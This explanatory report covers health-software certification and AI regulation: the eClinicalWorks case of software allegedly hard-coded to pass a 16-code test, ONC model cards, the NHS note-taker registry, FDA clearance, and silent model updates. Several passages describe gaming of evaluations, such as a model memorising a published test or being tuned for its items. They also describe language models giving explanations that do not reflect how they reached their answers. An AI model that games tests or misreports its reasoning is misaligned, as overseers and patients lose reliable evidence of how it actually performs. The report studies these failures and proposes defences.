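Standard drug codes let a doctor's software and a pharmacy's software recognise the same medicine. The certification criteria required EHR software to be able to retrieve any drug code from a complete database, but the test used only 16 codes. The government alleged that eClinicalWorks typed those 16 codes directly into its program instead of building the connection to the database. The software would then have returned all 16 codes correctly during the test, even though it could not retrieve codes from the full database.

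The complaint further alleged that the software's audit log did not accurately record users' actions, and that in some situations the software did not reliably record orders for scans or check for dangerous drug interactions. It also alleged that the software failed requirements meant to let a practice move its patients' data to a competitor's product. Separately, the government alleged that the company had paid customers kickbacks to promote its software. The kickbacks were worth almost $400,000, according to RACmonitor's *eClinicalWorks Not the First EHR Vendor Nabbed by the Feds*.

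Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency, brought the case as a whistleblower. He sued in Vermont under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money. The Justice Department joined the case, and eClinicalWorks settled on 31 May 2017 for $155 million. The company and three of its founders were jointly responsible for nearly all of it, and a developer and two project managers paid $80,000 between them. Delaney received about $30 million, roughly a fifth of the total. The claims remained allegations, with no court finding of liability.

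The eClinicalWorks settlement was so large because federal payments were involved. Doctors had claimed incentive payments on the basis that their software met the criteria. If it did not, those claims were false, and the government argued that eClinicalWorks had caused them. The states that pursued Illuminate Education over its data breach could not make a similar argument, and their settlement was about one-thirtieth of the size.

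The company also signed a five-year agreement with the HHS inspector general, whose terms went further than the certificate had:

- An outside organisation had to assess the company's software quality controls and report every six months.
- The company had to tell customers promptly about safety problems and keep a full list of them on its customer website.
- Customers could have updated versions of the software free of charge.
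- Customers could ask the company to transfer their data to another vendor without penalties or fees.

The right to a free transfer matters most for a list's power because it reduces the kind of lock-in that protected PowerSchool and Microsoft. The announced terms left eClinicalWorks on the market. Removing it would have hurt thousands of practices that had done nothing wrong.

ONC had already strengthened its own powers with an October 2016 rule, described in the Federal Register (2025), that let it review certified products directly, order corrections, and suspend or end a certification.

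### How a vendor can pass a test without complying

The inequality p × V > c assumes that a vendor either complies or doesn't. The eClinicalWorks allegations add a third choice, which is to build only what the test will check. Let f be the cost of faking compliance and L the loss if someone finds out. A vendor that cares only about money will fake compliance when

c − f > p × L.

Suppose building in a complete drug database costs $2 million, typing 16 codes costs almost nothing, and discovery would cost the vendor $155 million. Faking would then save money on average only if the chance of discovery were below about 1.3%. On these figures, faking looks unwise, but nobody could have known the size of the penalty in advance. Goodwin describes the settlement as the first under the False Claims Act to involve the incentive programme.

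Large payments can both discourage and encourage cheating. They raise L, because the vendor has more to lose, but they also make failing the test worse for the vendor. If a place on the list brought no money, few vendors would bother to fake anything. A vendor that can't finish the real feature before its customers' deadline may be certain to lose those customers if it is honest, but might keep them if it cheats.

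The simplest defence is to make the test unpredictable. If a tester picked one code at random from a database of 10,000, a program containing only 16 codes would pass 0.16% of the time. Partial faults are harder to catch and need a longer test. A program that handled 90% of drugs would pass a test of 16 random codes about 19% of the time, but a test of 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

In RACmonitor's *eClinicalWorks $155 Million Settlement*, health technology consultant Stanley Nachimson compared the case to that of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. He said the vendor had "figured out a way to beat the process".

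AI makes this kind of failure easier, even unintentionally. A model trained on the test questions may answer them well but do worse on similar questions that were not in its training data. A vendor could also give the model instructions for exactly the situations in a published test. An outsider reading eClinicalWorks' source code could have seen 16 drug codes where a database should have been, but nobody can tell from reading a model's weights that it has memorised a test.

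### Facts about predictive models

The certification criteria mostly covered functions such as recording an allergy or sending a prescription. By the 2020s EHR systems also contained predictive models, such as alerts for patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In January 2024 ONC issued a rule that extended certification to these models.

The rule used a broad definition. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that it covered technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to support decisions, whatever the risk involved. The requirement took full effect in January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog on health AI, summarises the 31 facts that certified software then had to make available to its users about each predictive tool it offered. They included:

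- who built the tool and who paid for it
- what it was for, and for which patients
- its known risks and limits
- the data it had learned from
- how someone had validated it, and how well it performed
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools and keep the information up to date. Many people called this information a "model card".

A children's hospital considering a sepsis alert might learn from the card that the developer trained and tested it only on adults in three city hospitals. The rule set no minimum level of accuracy, so it wouldn't have stopped the developer from selling the alert, but the hospital would have had a reason to refuse it or run a trial first. The cities request much the same information in their fact sheets, but EHR vendors had to supply it to keep a certificate their customers needed.

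In December 2025 ONC proposed removing the model cards as part of a much larger cut to the programme, which would have ended 34 of its 60 criteria and revised seven. According to *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, ONC wanted to drop the cards because they had not been shown to be clinically useful and because the White House wanted to deregulate AI.

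ONC released the HTI-5 final rule on 26 October 2026, cutting 14 certification criteria and revising seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). Developers will no longer have to display the facts, update them, or undergo certification audits of how they monitor their models for drift, the loss of accuracy as patients and practice change (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Those changes take effect on 28 December 2026, so the full requirement will have lasted just under two years.

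### Were the model cards worth keeping?

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients and that the cost of producing them discouraged investment. It also argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for federal rules against discrimination. Tom Keane, who heads ONC, said certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling". HHS expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion over time.

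The point about clinicians is probably right. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert at 3 a.m. needs to look at the patient and has no time to read about training data. But a large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards, and some said that the real readers were the hospital committees that choose, buy and monitor these tools. A committee might read a card once before a purchase and once a year afterwards, and counts of how often clinicians open cards don't include that use.

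Dividing oversight among regulators also leaves gaps. Nonalgorithmic notes that many of the decision tools inside EHR systems fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so only the discrimination rules cover them. Those rules would not help a hospital whose sepsis alert worked equally badly for all patients.

ONC's treatment of the privacy and security criteria makes its decision on the cards harder to defend. It proposed removing all 13 criteria but kept them after most commenters objected. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investment newsletter that picks the EHR vendor Oracle as its stock idea, reports that small and rural providers were the most worried because they were least able to get such features written into a contract. Gayed defends the different treatment, arguing that buyers can't easily verify security themselves, while the way a vendor explains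 its AI is a design choice that the market can judge.

But a small hospital can't easily verify a predictive model either. With an analyst, it could compare a year of alerts with what happened to its patients, but it can't find out what data the developer used unless the developer tells it. The argument from weak bargaining power therefore applies to model cards at least as strongly as to encryption. A better argument for ONC's position is that it had seen no benefit from the cards that justified their cost, and that they burdened a fairly small group of developers. Two years is a short time to find evidence of a benefit, but the people who wanted to keep the cards don't appear to have produced much.

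The EHR Association (2026), the vendors' trade body, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations but did not say whether model cards were among them.

Hospitals can still ask for the 31 facts. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing them into purchase contracts and requiring them again with every model update. It also suggests recording how often staff override a tool. A Medicare pilot that uses AI to screen treatment requests in six states shows the value of such records. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians reversed more than half of the cases the AI had not approved. A model card would not contain that figure, because it comes from comparing the tool's answers with the clinicians' decisions.

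The final rule also weakens testing in other areas, moving the US programme towards self-certification there. Vendors of certified products must still follow a safety-minded design process to reduce the chance that a confusing screen leads to a mistake, but according to Gayed, they can now attest that they did so instead of running laboratory tests with users. They also no longer have to file annual plans for testing their products in real use.

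### AI note-takers in the NHS

England has started with self-certification for AI note-takers, which the NHS calls ambient voice technology. An AI note-taker records a conversation between a clinician and a patient, transcribes it, and drafts a summary for the patient's record. The clinician should check the draft before saving it. Nearly everything such a product does depends on how its model behaves. Encryption does not stop the model from leaving out, for example, a patient's statement that penicillin gives her a rash.

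NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, published guidance on AI note-takers in April 2025. In June its national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, warned NHS organisations that staff were widely using products that did not meet its standards. He later called a national registry of suppliers a "tactical response" to the way the NHS was using the technology, according to Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry*.

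NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, the official notice to suppliers, sets three main conditions of entry.

**Medical device status.** The product must be a class 1 medical device, the lowest-risk class. Manufacturers of these devices generally declare their own compliance with the rules and then register with the regulator.

A current assessment under the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, the NHS's standard checklist for digital products, covers clinical safety, data protection, security, compatibility with other systems, and ease of use. For clinical safety, the supplier must identify hazards, such as a missed allergy, and document how it controls them.

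The supplier must show that the product helps in the kind of NHS setting it is meant for. Case studies and reports count as evidence.

These conditions deal with behaviour more directly than most school or city lists do, because a supplier has to identify and record what could go wrong with a note. But none of them sets a limit on errors. A supplier could list missed allergies as a hazard, name the clinician's check as the control, and never count how many allergies its product misses.

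NHS England's ambient voice registry opened in January 2026 with 19 suppliers, including Microsoft, Heidi Health and Tortus, as listed in HTN's *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry* (2026). It had 23 suppliers by 28 April and 30 by July.

### Who checks the note-takers

HTN's *NHS England plans self-certified supplier registry for ambient voice technology solutions* quotes the original aim, a platform where suppliers could "self-declare compliance". NHS England's notice says that suppliers submit an application and supporting documents for review. But NHS England's page for buyers, *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*, says that all assurance and decision-making "sits with your local NHS organisation, not NHS England". The hospital or GP practice therefore has to decide whether the product is safe, even though the paperwork is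 reviewed centrally.

This division of labour could work, since a hospital knows its own patients and systems. But it loses the main benefit of a shared list, because around 200 NHS trusts and thousands of GP practices would each have to test the same 30 products. Most practices have nobody who could do the testing. FedRAMP's reliance on agencies has the same weakness.

Official language makes over-reliance on the registry more likely. When the speech technology company G2 Speech joined, Digital Health's *New AI-scribing firm added to NHS England's supplier registry* (2026) said it "has been recognised as a self-certified supplier". A busy practice manager may remember "recognised" and forget "self-certified". *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes the registry as an accepted list of suppliers with a store of evidence to speed up local checks. That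 evidence is probably the most useful part of the registry, if buyers read it.

Buyers are also under pressure to move fast. NHS England directs NHS organisations to deploy AI note-takers "at pace" over the next three years, and reports that emergency departments using them saw 13.4% more patients per shift. A gain of that size would help patients who now wait for hours. But the figure measures speed, and a department could see more patients while its notes got slightly worse. An omission might do no harm until another doctor relied on the record months later.

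In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (2025), Asgari and colleagues at Tortus, one of the listed suppliers, had clinicians check nearly 13,000 sentences of AI-written notes. About 1.5% of the sentences contained something that the consultation did not support, and the notes left out about 3.5% of what they should have included. If errors fell independently, a 20-sentence note would have roughly a one in four chance of containing at least one unsupported statement. Many such errors are trivial. The figures also average over many versions of the system, some much worse than others, and the team reduced serious errors by changing its instructions to the model. Models have improved since. But Tortus was testing its own product, so a hospital can't use the results to compare the 30 listed suppliers.

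NHS England plans to add criteria specific to AI and language models, covering safety governance and performance monitoring. In *Welcoming the AVT Self-Certification Registry*, Sharma, writing for Tandem Health, one of the 30 suppliers on the registry, goes further and calls for shared benchmarks on quality of care, accuracy and usability. A supplier that believes its notes are better than its rivals' has good reason to ask for this, because all 30 currently have the same status.

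### Testing, money and gaming

| | US certified EHR software | NHS note-taker registry |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | Working software functions, privacy and security; from 2025 to late 2026, facts about predictive models | Class 1 device status, the NHS digital checklist, evidence of benefit |
| Who checks | Accredited independent testers, with some attestation by vendors | The supplier, then each local NHS body |
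| What removal costs the vendor | Customers who need certified software for federal programmes | A place on a national shortlist |
| When the product changes | Certified functions must keep working, and ONC can review products in use | Each local body decides whether to check again |

Money explains most of the difference in how much pressure each list can put on vendors. US hospitals moved to certified software because the government paid them to and later penalised those that didn't. An NHS hospital can buy from outside the registry, so a supplier removed from it would lose some convenience and credibility but keep any customer who still wanted its product. But the order to deploy quickly gives the registry more influence, since a hospital in a hurry will probably start there.

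An approved-vendor list tied to money can become harder to enforce once most buyers use products on it. More than 99% of US hospitals now have certified software, so ending a large vendor's certification would put its customers' standing in federal programmes at risk. ONC has had the power to do this since 2016, but it would face the same difficulty that FedRAMP faced with Microsoft's GCC High. Fines and free data transfers, as in the eClinicalWorks settlement, put the cost on the vendor and help its customers to leave.

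A test that vendors can cheat on may still be better than a declaration. The 16 codes gave prosecutors a specific fact to put in a complaint. If certification had required only a statement that the software "supports standardized drug codes", eClinicalWorks could have argued that it did, for some drugs. The whistleblower's reward also mattered, because it gave a technician outside the company a reason to go to court. Neither the Student Privacy Pledge nor the NHS registry offers a reward for finding false claims.

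The NHS could test note-takers centrally at a modest cost. Actors could record 100 scripted consultations in a range of accents, each with planted details such as an allergy, a changed dose, or a symptom the patient denies. Running the recordings through all 30 products would produce 3,000 notes. At five minutes a note, clinicians would need about 250 hours to mark them, less than seven weeks' work for one person. NHS England could publish how many planted details each product missed and how many details it invented. To avoid repeating the problem of the 16 codes, it would have to keep the scripts secret and write new ones for each round.

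## FDA clearance of AI medical devices

AI that reads X-rays is regulated more strictly than hospital records software or AI note-takers. In the United States, a company generally can't sell a medical device until the FDA has reviewed it, so a device that fails the review can't be sold anywhere in the country. But for most AI devices, the FDA checks whether the product is equivalent to an older one and doesn't require proof that patients do better with it.

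### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes, from class I (lowest risk) to class III (highest risk). According to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, a device's risk and novelty determine its route to market, and many class I and some class II devices need no review.

| Route | Kind of device | What the maker has to show | AI devices by August 2024 |
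|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Similar to one already lawfully sold | It is "substantially equivalent" to the older device | 877 |
| De Novo | New kind, low or moderate risk | It is reasonably safe and effective, under controls the FDA sets for that kind of device | 22 |
| Premarket approval | High risk | It is reasonably safe and effective, on its own evidence | 2 |

The counts come from Windecker, Baj and colleagues' *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), which covers all 903 AI devices on the FDA's public list at the time. Two of the devices were exempt from review.

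A new device is substantially equivalent to an older one, which regulators call the predicate, if it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. Its technology may differ, as long as the differences don't raise new kinds of safety questions. For instance, the maker of a program that flags suspected strokes on brain scans can show that it is about as accurate as an older program that does the same. The maker doesn't have to show that patients recover better when doctors use the program.

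The 510(k) comparison with a predicate device is quick. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez et al., 2025) reports that 510(k) devices cleared in 2024 took a median of 151 days, compared with 372 for De Novo. But if each device may be two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, the fifth in a chain could be eight points less sensitive than the first, even though every comparison passed. Windecker and colleagues also point out that a device its maker has voluntarily recalled can still serve as a predicate.

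### The public list as a purchasing gate

The FDA publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorized, with links to a summary of each decision. The list had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). About three-quarters are for radiology. There are fewer distinct products than entries, because a maker can file several applications for one product. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint with data to April 2026, counted 1,080 radiology entries for 870 devices.

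A hospital that is offered an AI tool can look it up in the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* and read what the FDA cleared it to do. A tool missing from the list may still be authorized. The FDA finds AI devices mainly by searching for AI-related terms in their documents, and it warns that some authorized devices will appear only in a later update. A listing also doesn't mean that the FDA recommends the product.

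Little research seems to exist on how hospital purchasing committees weigh clearance, but doctors appear to trust it a great deal. In *1,357 Devices Cleared, 3 Tested*, a physician's newsletter, Ashoo (2026) writes that most clinicians assume a cleared device must work, and admits to having done the same. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* urges health care leaders to look more closely at the testing behind cleared products. Insurers add to clearance's influence, since many pay for cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that they help patients.

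### When a change needs a new application

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. A maker with 510(k) clearance needs a new clearance before making a major change to the device's intended use or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A maker with premarket approval generally has to submit another application for any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

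The manufacturer is the first to judge which changes are significant. If it decides that a change is minor, it records the decision in its own files and releases the new version. Fixing a typo in a menu is clearly minor and teaching a model to look for a second disease is clearly significant, but retraining a model on more images of the same kind is harder to classify because every answer the model gives may shift slightly.

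Makers have usually avoided the problem by selling "locked" models, which don't learn from the patients they are used on. A locked model can still become less accurate if a hospital buys new scanners or starts treating a different population. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on monitoring medical AI, notes that the FDA's database of adverse events can't detect a gradual loss of accuracy because makers don't have to report one.

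### The predetermined change control plan

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA a way to approve changes in advance. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, and if the FDA authorizes it, the maker can later make the listed changes without applying again. The details are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), final guidance that the agency reissued in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

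1. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes, how often the maker expects to make them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, including the pass mark for a new version.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the testing controls the risks.

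The changes should maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness and must keep it within its intended use. Typical examples are retraining to improve accuracy, adding compatible scanners, and tuning the model for a group of patients within the population it already covers. The FDA will also consider plans for models that update automatically, though it advises makers to discuss such plans with the agency early.

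The FDA approves the tests in advance, but the maker runs them and keeps the results in its own records. The FDA doesn't normally see the results before the new version reaches hospitals. The protection depends on how good the tests are and whether the maker follows them. If the maker departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order to stop its sale.

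Another safeguard is that a company using the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not with one the maker changed later under the plan. A version that only its maker has tested therefore can't become the benchmark for the next device.

### An invented X-ray tool

A hypothetical software product scans adults' chest X-rays for a collapsed lung and moves suspicious ones to the front of the radiologist's queue. When the FDA cleared it, it flagged 90% of collapsed lungs (its sensitivity) and gave false alarms on 10% of the other X-rays. Its update plan lets the company retrain the model once a year on new X-rays from the types of machine the software already supports.

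The company has to test each new version on 500 X-rays that show a collapsed lung and 2,000 that don't, all from hospitals that supplied no training images. The version must pass two tests:

- The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity, which is the range of true values that fit the result, must lie entirely above 88%.
- It must give false alarms on no more than 10% of the other X-rays.

After a year, the retrained model flags 460 of the 500 collapsed lungs, or 92%, and gives false alarms on 9% of the rest. The confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 89% to 94%, so it passes. The company updates the instructions, tells its customers, files the results and releases the new version without a new application. With only 100 collapsed lungs in the test, the same 92% would have given an interval from about 85% to 96%, and the version would have failed, so the plan needs to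 fix the size of the test as well as the floor.

The company then discovers that the same model can spot broken ribs just as accurately. Adding that feature requires a new application, because the plan covers only collapsed lungs. In similar examples from the FDA's guidance, a tool that checks the position of feeding tubes can be improved at that task under its plan but cannot be extended to flag collapsed lungs.

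A listed change can also fall outside the plan if the company doesn't follow the protocol. If the protocol requires three radiologists to agree on the correct answer for each test image and the company uses two, the company will probably need a new application even if the retrained model does well.

A model can also meet a single floor while failing one group of patients. Suppose that 100 of the 500 collapsed lungs were on X-rays from portable machines, which staff wheel to patients too ill to move. The new model might flag 380 of the 400 from fixed machines but only 80 of the 100 from portable ones. It still passes with a total of 460, but it misses one in five collapsed lungs on the portable X-rays. If the old version missed one in ten there, the update has doubled the misses among these patients. A separate floor for portable machines would have stopped the release. The guidance prompts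 makers to say how they will detect changes in particular groups of patients, but each plan has its own floors.

At least one maker has used a plan much as the FDA intended. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a tool that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease who correctly test negative). The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version performed no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

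### How many devices have a plan

Few makers of AI devices have used predetermined change control plans. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues searched FDA databases for the 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025. They found plans for 43 of them, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026).

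Almarie and colleagues reported a much higher share, 16.7% (28 of the 168 devices they counted for 2024). They counted plans that appeared in the decision summaries, while the later team counted plans that the FDA had authorized, which may explain some of the gap. The radiology preprint found 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025, so use is growing. For nine of the 34, the FDA's database did not match the decision summary, and someone had to resolve the discrepancy by hand. A hospital may therefore struggle to find out whether a product it owns can change in this way.

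Hospitals may also miss the changes themselves. Only 74% of the plans that Dabek and colleagues examined had a public description of how the maker would notify users. Of those, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions, 33% on a message in the software and 30% on writing to customers directly, and some used more than one method. A radiologist who has used a tool for two years is unlikely to reread its instructions. In their preprint, Dabek and colleagues also found no public summary that gave a threshold at which falling accuracy would trigger retraining.

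Dabek and colleagues consider the low uptake a missed opportunity and say that the barriers remain unidentified. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a 2026 paper on similar plans for Europe, points out that a plan covers only changes a maker can foresee, which is probably one barrier. A company that expects to replace its model with a new design in two years can't describe that design today. Since the median review takes about five months, the company may prefer to apply again when the design is ready.

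### What makers disclose about testing

A hospital often learns little about a device's clinical performance from the summary behind its clearance. Windecker and colleagues found that the summaries for 505 of 903 devices (56%) reported a study of clinical performance. For 24% the summary stated that there had been none, and the other 20% didn't specify. About half of the 505 summaries did not describe the study's design. Most of the other studies used old records, which costs less but can't show how doctors act on the tool's advice. Only 41 studies followed patients forward in time without randomizing them, and 12 were randomized trials. Sensitivity figures were available for 183 devices.

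Reporting does not look much better for more recent devices. Of the devices that Almarie and colleagues studied for 2024, 29% had reported figures for both sensitivity and specificity, and 15.5% had reported data on the race or ethnicity of the test patients.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) covers the AI devices authorized by early December 2025. The researchers followed links from FDA summaries to the US register of clinical trials and searched the medical literature. They could link 34 devices to a registered trial, and only three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival or the ability to live independently.

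This method would miss a trial that the FDA's summary didn't mention, so three is probably an undercount. A triage tool might not need a trial that measures survival if other research has already shown that faster treatment saves lives. But it would still need evidence that it speeds up treatment, and only three of the other trials measured things like workflow.

### Recalls

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recall events among them. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these events. Seventy-nine of the 182 events (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. A recall doesn't always remove a device, since makers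 can often correct it where it is in use.

Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year and medical specialty. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. These companies may also have more customers to notice faults. The Department of Health and Human Services told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

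A later study makes the link between testing and recalls look weaker. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled by August 2024. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjusting for other features, the researchers found that devices whose summaries didn't say whether there had been a study had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study. The interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true difference could be zero.

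Hardware mattered more, as makers had recalled 12% of the products that combined software with a physical device but only 2% of software-only products. An AI-equipped scanner can be recalled for a faulty cable, which has nothing to do with its AI model. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for this difference, which may partly explain their higher figure. These two studies can't establish that better testing prevents recalls, though it may well do so.

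Of the 182 recall events, 108 were still unresolved when Lee and colleagues finished their study, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

### Accuracy at other hospitals

An AI device can work well where its maker tested it and badly elsewhere, because the patients may be older or sicker, the scanners may come from another manufacturer, and the staff may position people differently. Hospitals often can't tell how well the test results apply to them. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared by 2023. Only 127 of their summaries gave the locations of the test sites, and the median among those was four sites.

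The best-known failure of this kind involved a sepsis alert that the FDA had not cleared. Epic, which sells records software, made the alert, and more than half of US hospitals had used it. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while flagging 18% of all hospital patients for staff to check.

A hospital can test a tool on its own past X-rays before buying, but a small hospital won't learn much. If it finds 40 collapsed lungs in its archive and the tool flags 36, the estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 77% to 96%, which is too wide to tell an excellent tool from a poor one. Ten such hospitals that pooled their archives would have 400 cases and an interval about six points wide. They could also see whether the tool did much worse at any one of them.

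### Tools outside review

Whether a product is legally a medical device depends on what its maker intends it for, such as diagnosing or treating disease. A general chatbot marketed without medical claims usually falls outside the definition, even if doctors ask it about drug doses every day. The same model could need FDA review if the company advertised it for diagnosing skin cancer.

The 21st Century Cures Act, passed in 2016, also excludes some software that advises clinicians. Glacis' *FDA Regulatory Framework for AI/ML Devices*, a vendor's guide, gives the main conditions. The software must show the basis for its recommendation, let the clinician review that basis independently, and not be meant to replace the clinician's judgement. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify.

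In January 2026 the FDA loosened its reading of this exclusion in revised guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The 2022 version generally treated software that gave one recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. A program that reads a patient's record and names a single antibiotic could therefore reach hospitals without FDA review.

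There is a reasonable case for showing a doctor a single recommendation, because a doctor who also sees the guideline behind it can check it as easily as a list of five. But people tend to accept a single confident answer, especially when they are busy. Language models also make the condition about independent review harder to meet, because they can produce a convincing explanation that isn't how they reached their answer. A doctor may then approve the reasoning on the screen without having reviewed the real basis.

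The FDA has barely begun to authorize devices that use language models. Mesko wrote in September 2026 that it had authorized none, but IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, says the agency cleared UpDoc, which uses language models to talk to patients, in December 2025. In August 2026 the agency requested feedback on a discussion paper about how to assess the risks of generative AI devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Taylor (2026) reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

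### What clearance rewards

Makers of imaging software can't avoid FDA review by changing how they describe their products, and many apply for clearance. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025. Some of these companies would probably have tested their products less if clearance weren't required.

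A petition in October 2025 would have weakened the clearance requirement. According to the American College of Radiology (ACR), a manufacturer with one cleared detection or triage tool could have launched similar tools without an application if it monitored them after sale. Frequent small improvements would have reached hospitals sooner, but RSNA, a society of radiologists, objected that the exemption would also cover entirely new products built on new designs or data. The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, the agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale.

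Clearance does little to reward testing beyond the minimum. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors value AI health start-ups more for getting clearance than for showing that their products benefit patients, and that insurers' payments are also tied to clearance. A company that spends an extra $2 million on a randomized trial gets the same status as a rival that only compared its tool with an older one on stored images.

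The maker of a product that gives advice in words can choose whether to seek clearance. Suppose testing and applying would cost $1 million. A maker of stroke-detection software might earn an extra $5 million from clearance because its customers could then bill insurers, so it applies. A company that sells a general chatbot to hospitals might earn only an extra $300,000 from being allowed to say that it diagnoses disease, because doctors will ask it about diagnoses anyway, so it leaves out the claim and does not apply. Patients therefore get advice from an untested chatbot, which may affect more decisions than the tested stroke software.

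Nobody appears to have counted how many companies word their claims to avoid review. There is better evidence that makers exaggerate their claims after clearance. Almarie and colleagues cite a review in which nearly a fifth of AI devices sold in the US were advertised as having abilities beyond what the FDA had cleared. A hospital can catch this by comparing the sales brochure with the FDA's summary.

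Clearance therefore seems to encourage makers of imaging tools to do only modest testing, and makers of text-based tools to claim less in writing. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring studies that follow patients forward in time, or clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming evidence. An expiry date would reward testing after sale, when the maker can learn from real patients. It would also be easier to enforce than recalling a tool that hospitals depend on, because hospitals would know the expiry date at purchase and could plan for a replacement. But it would apply only to products that need clearance, so it would slightly increase the incentive to avoid review.

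## AI models that change after approval

An expiry date would limit how long a hospital could rely on an old clearance, but an AI model can change within days of a check, and in most schools and government offices nobody has to approve the change. A silent update is a change to a model or its instructions that alters its behaviour when the buyer isn't told and the product keeps its name. The product's certificate is then out of date.

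### What can change under the same name

After a district approves an AI reading tutor in August, the company could change it in several ways by Christmas without changing how the login page looks. It could retrain the model, which changes its weights, the numbers it learned in training. It could round those numbers to make the model cheaper to run, which can alter its answers. It could rewrite the model's hidden instructions, replacing an instruction to correct each mistake with one to keep the pupil motivated. It could loosen the safety filters, separate programs that block some questions and answers, after teachers complain that they blocked a novel about war. Or it could switch to another company's model.

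Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had three incidents in 2025 in which altered hidden instructions reached users. Its maker blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. In January 2026 Together AI, which runs other developers' models for paying customers, redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, newer one. It recorded the switch in its public changelog, but software that requested the old model by name would have started getting the new one's answers.

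Vendors also add AI to products that had none when a district approved them. Google's AI search summaries reached Los Angeles pupils this way. Tom Ashley, an education strategist at the technology seller CDW, writes in EdTech Magazine's *How To Manage AI Feature Creep in K–12 Ed Tech* (2026) that a classroom tool a district last updated two years ago may now have AI capabilities. He advises districts to keep an inventory of their AI tools, require vendors to give notice before adding AI, and put someone in charge who can pause a rollout.

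### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

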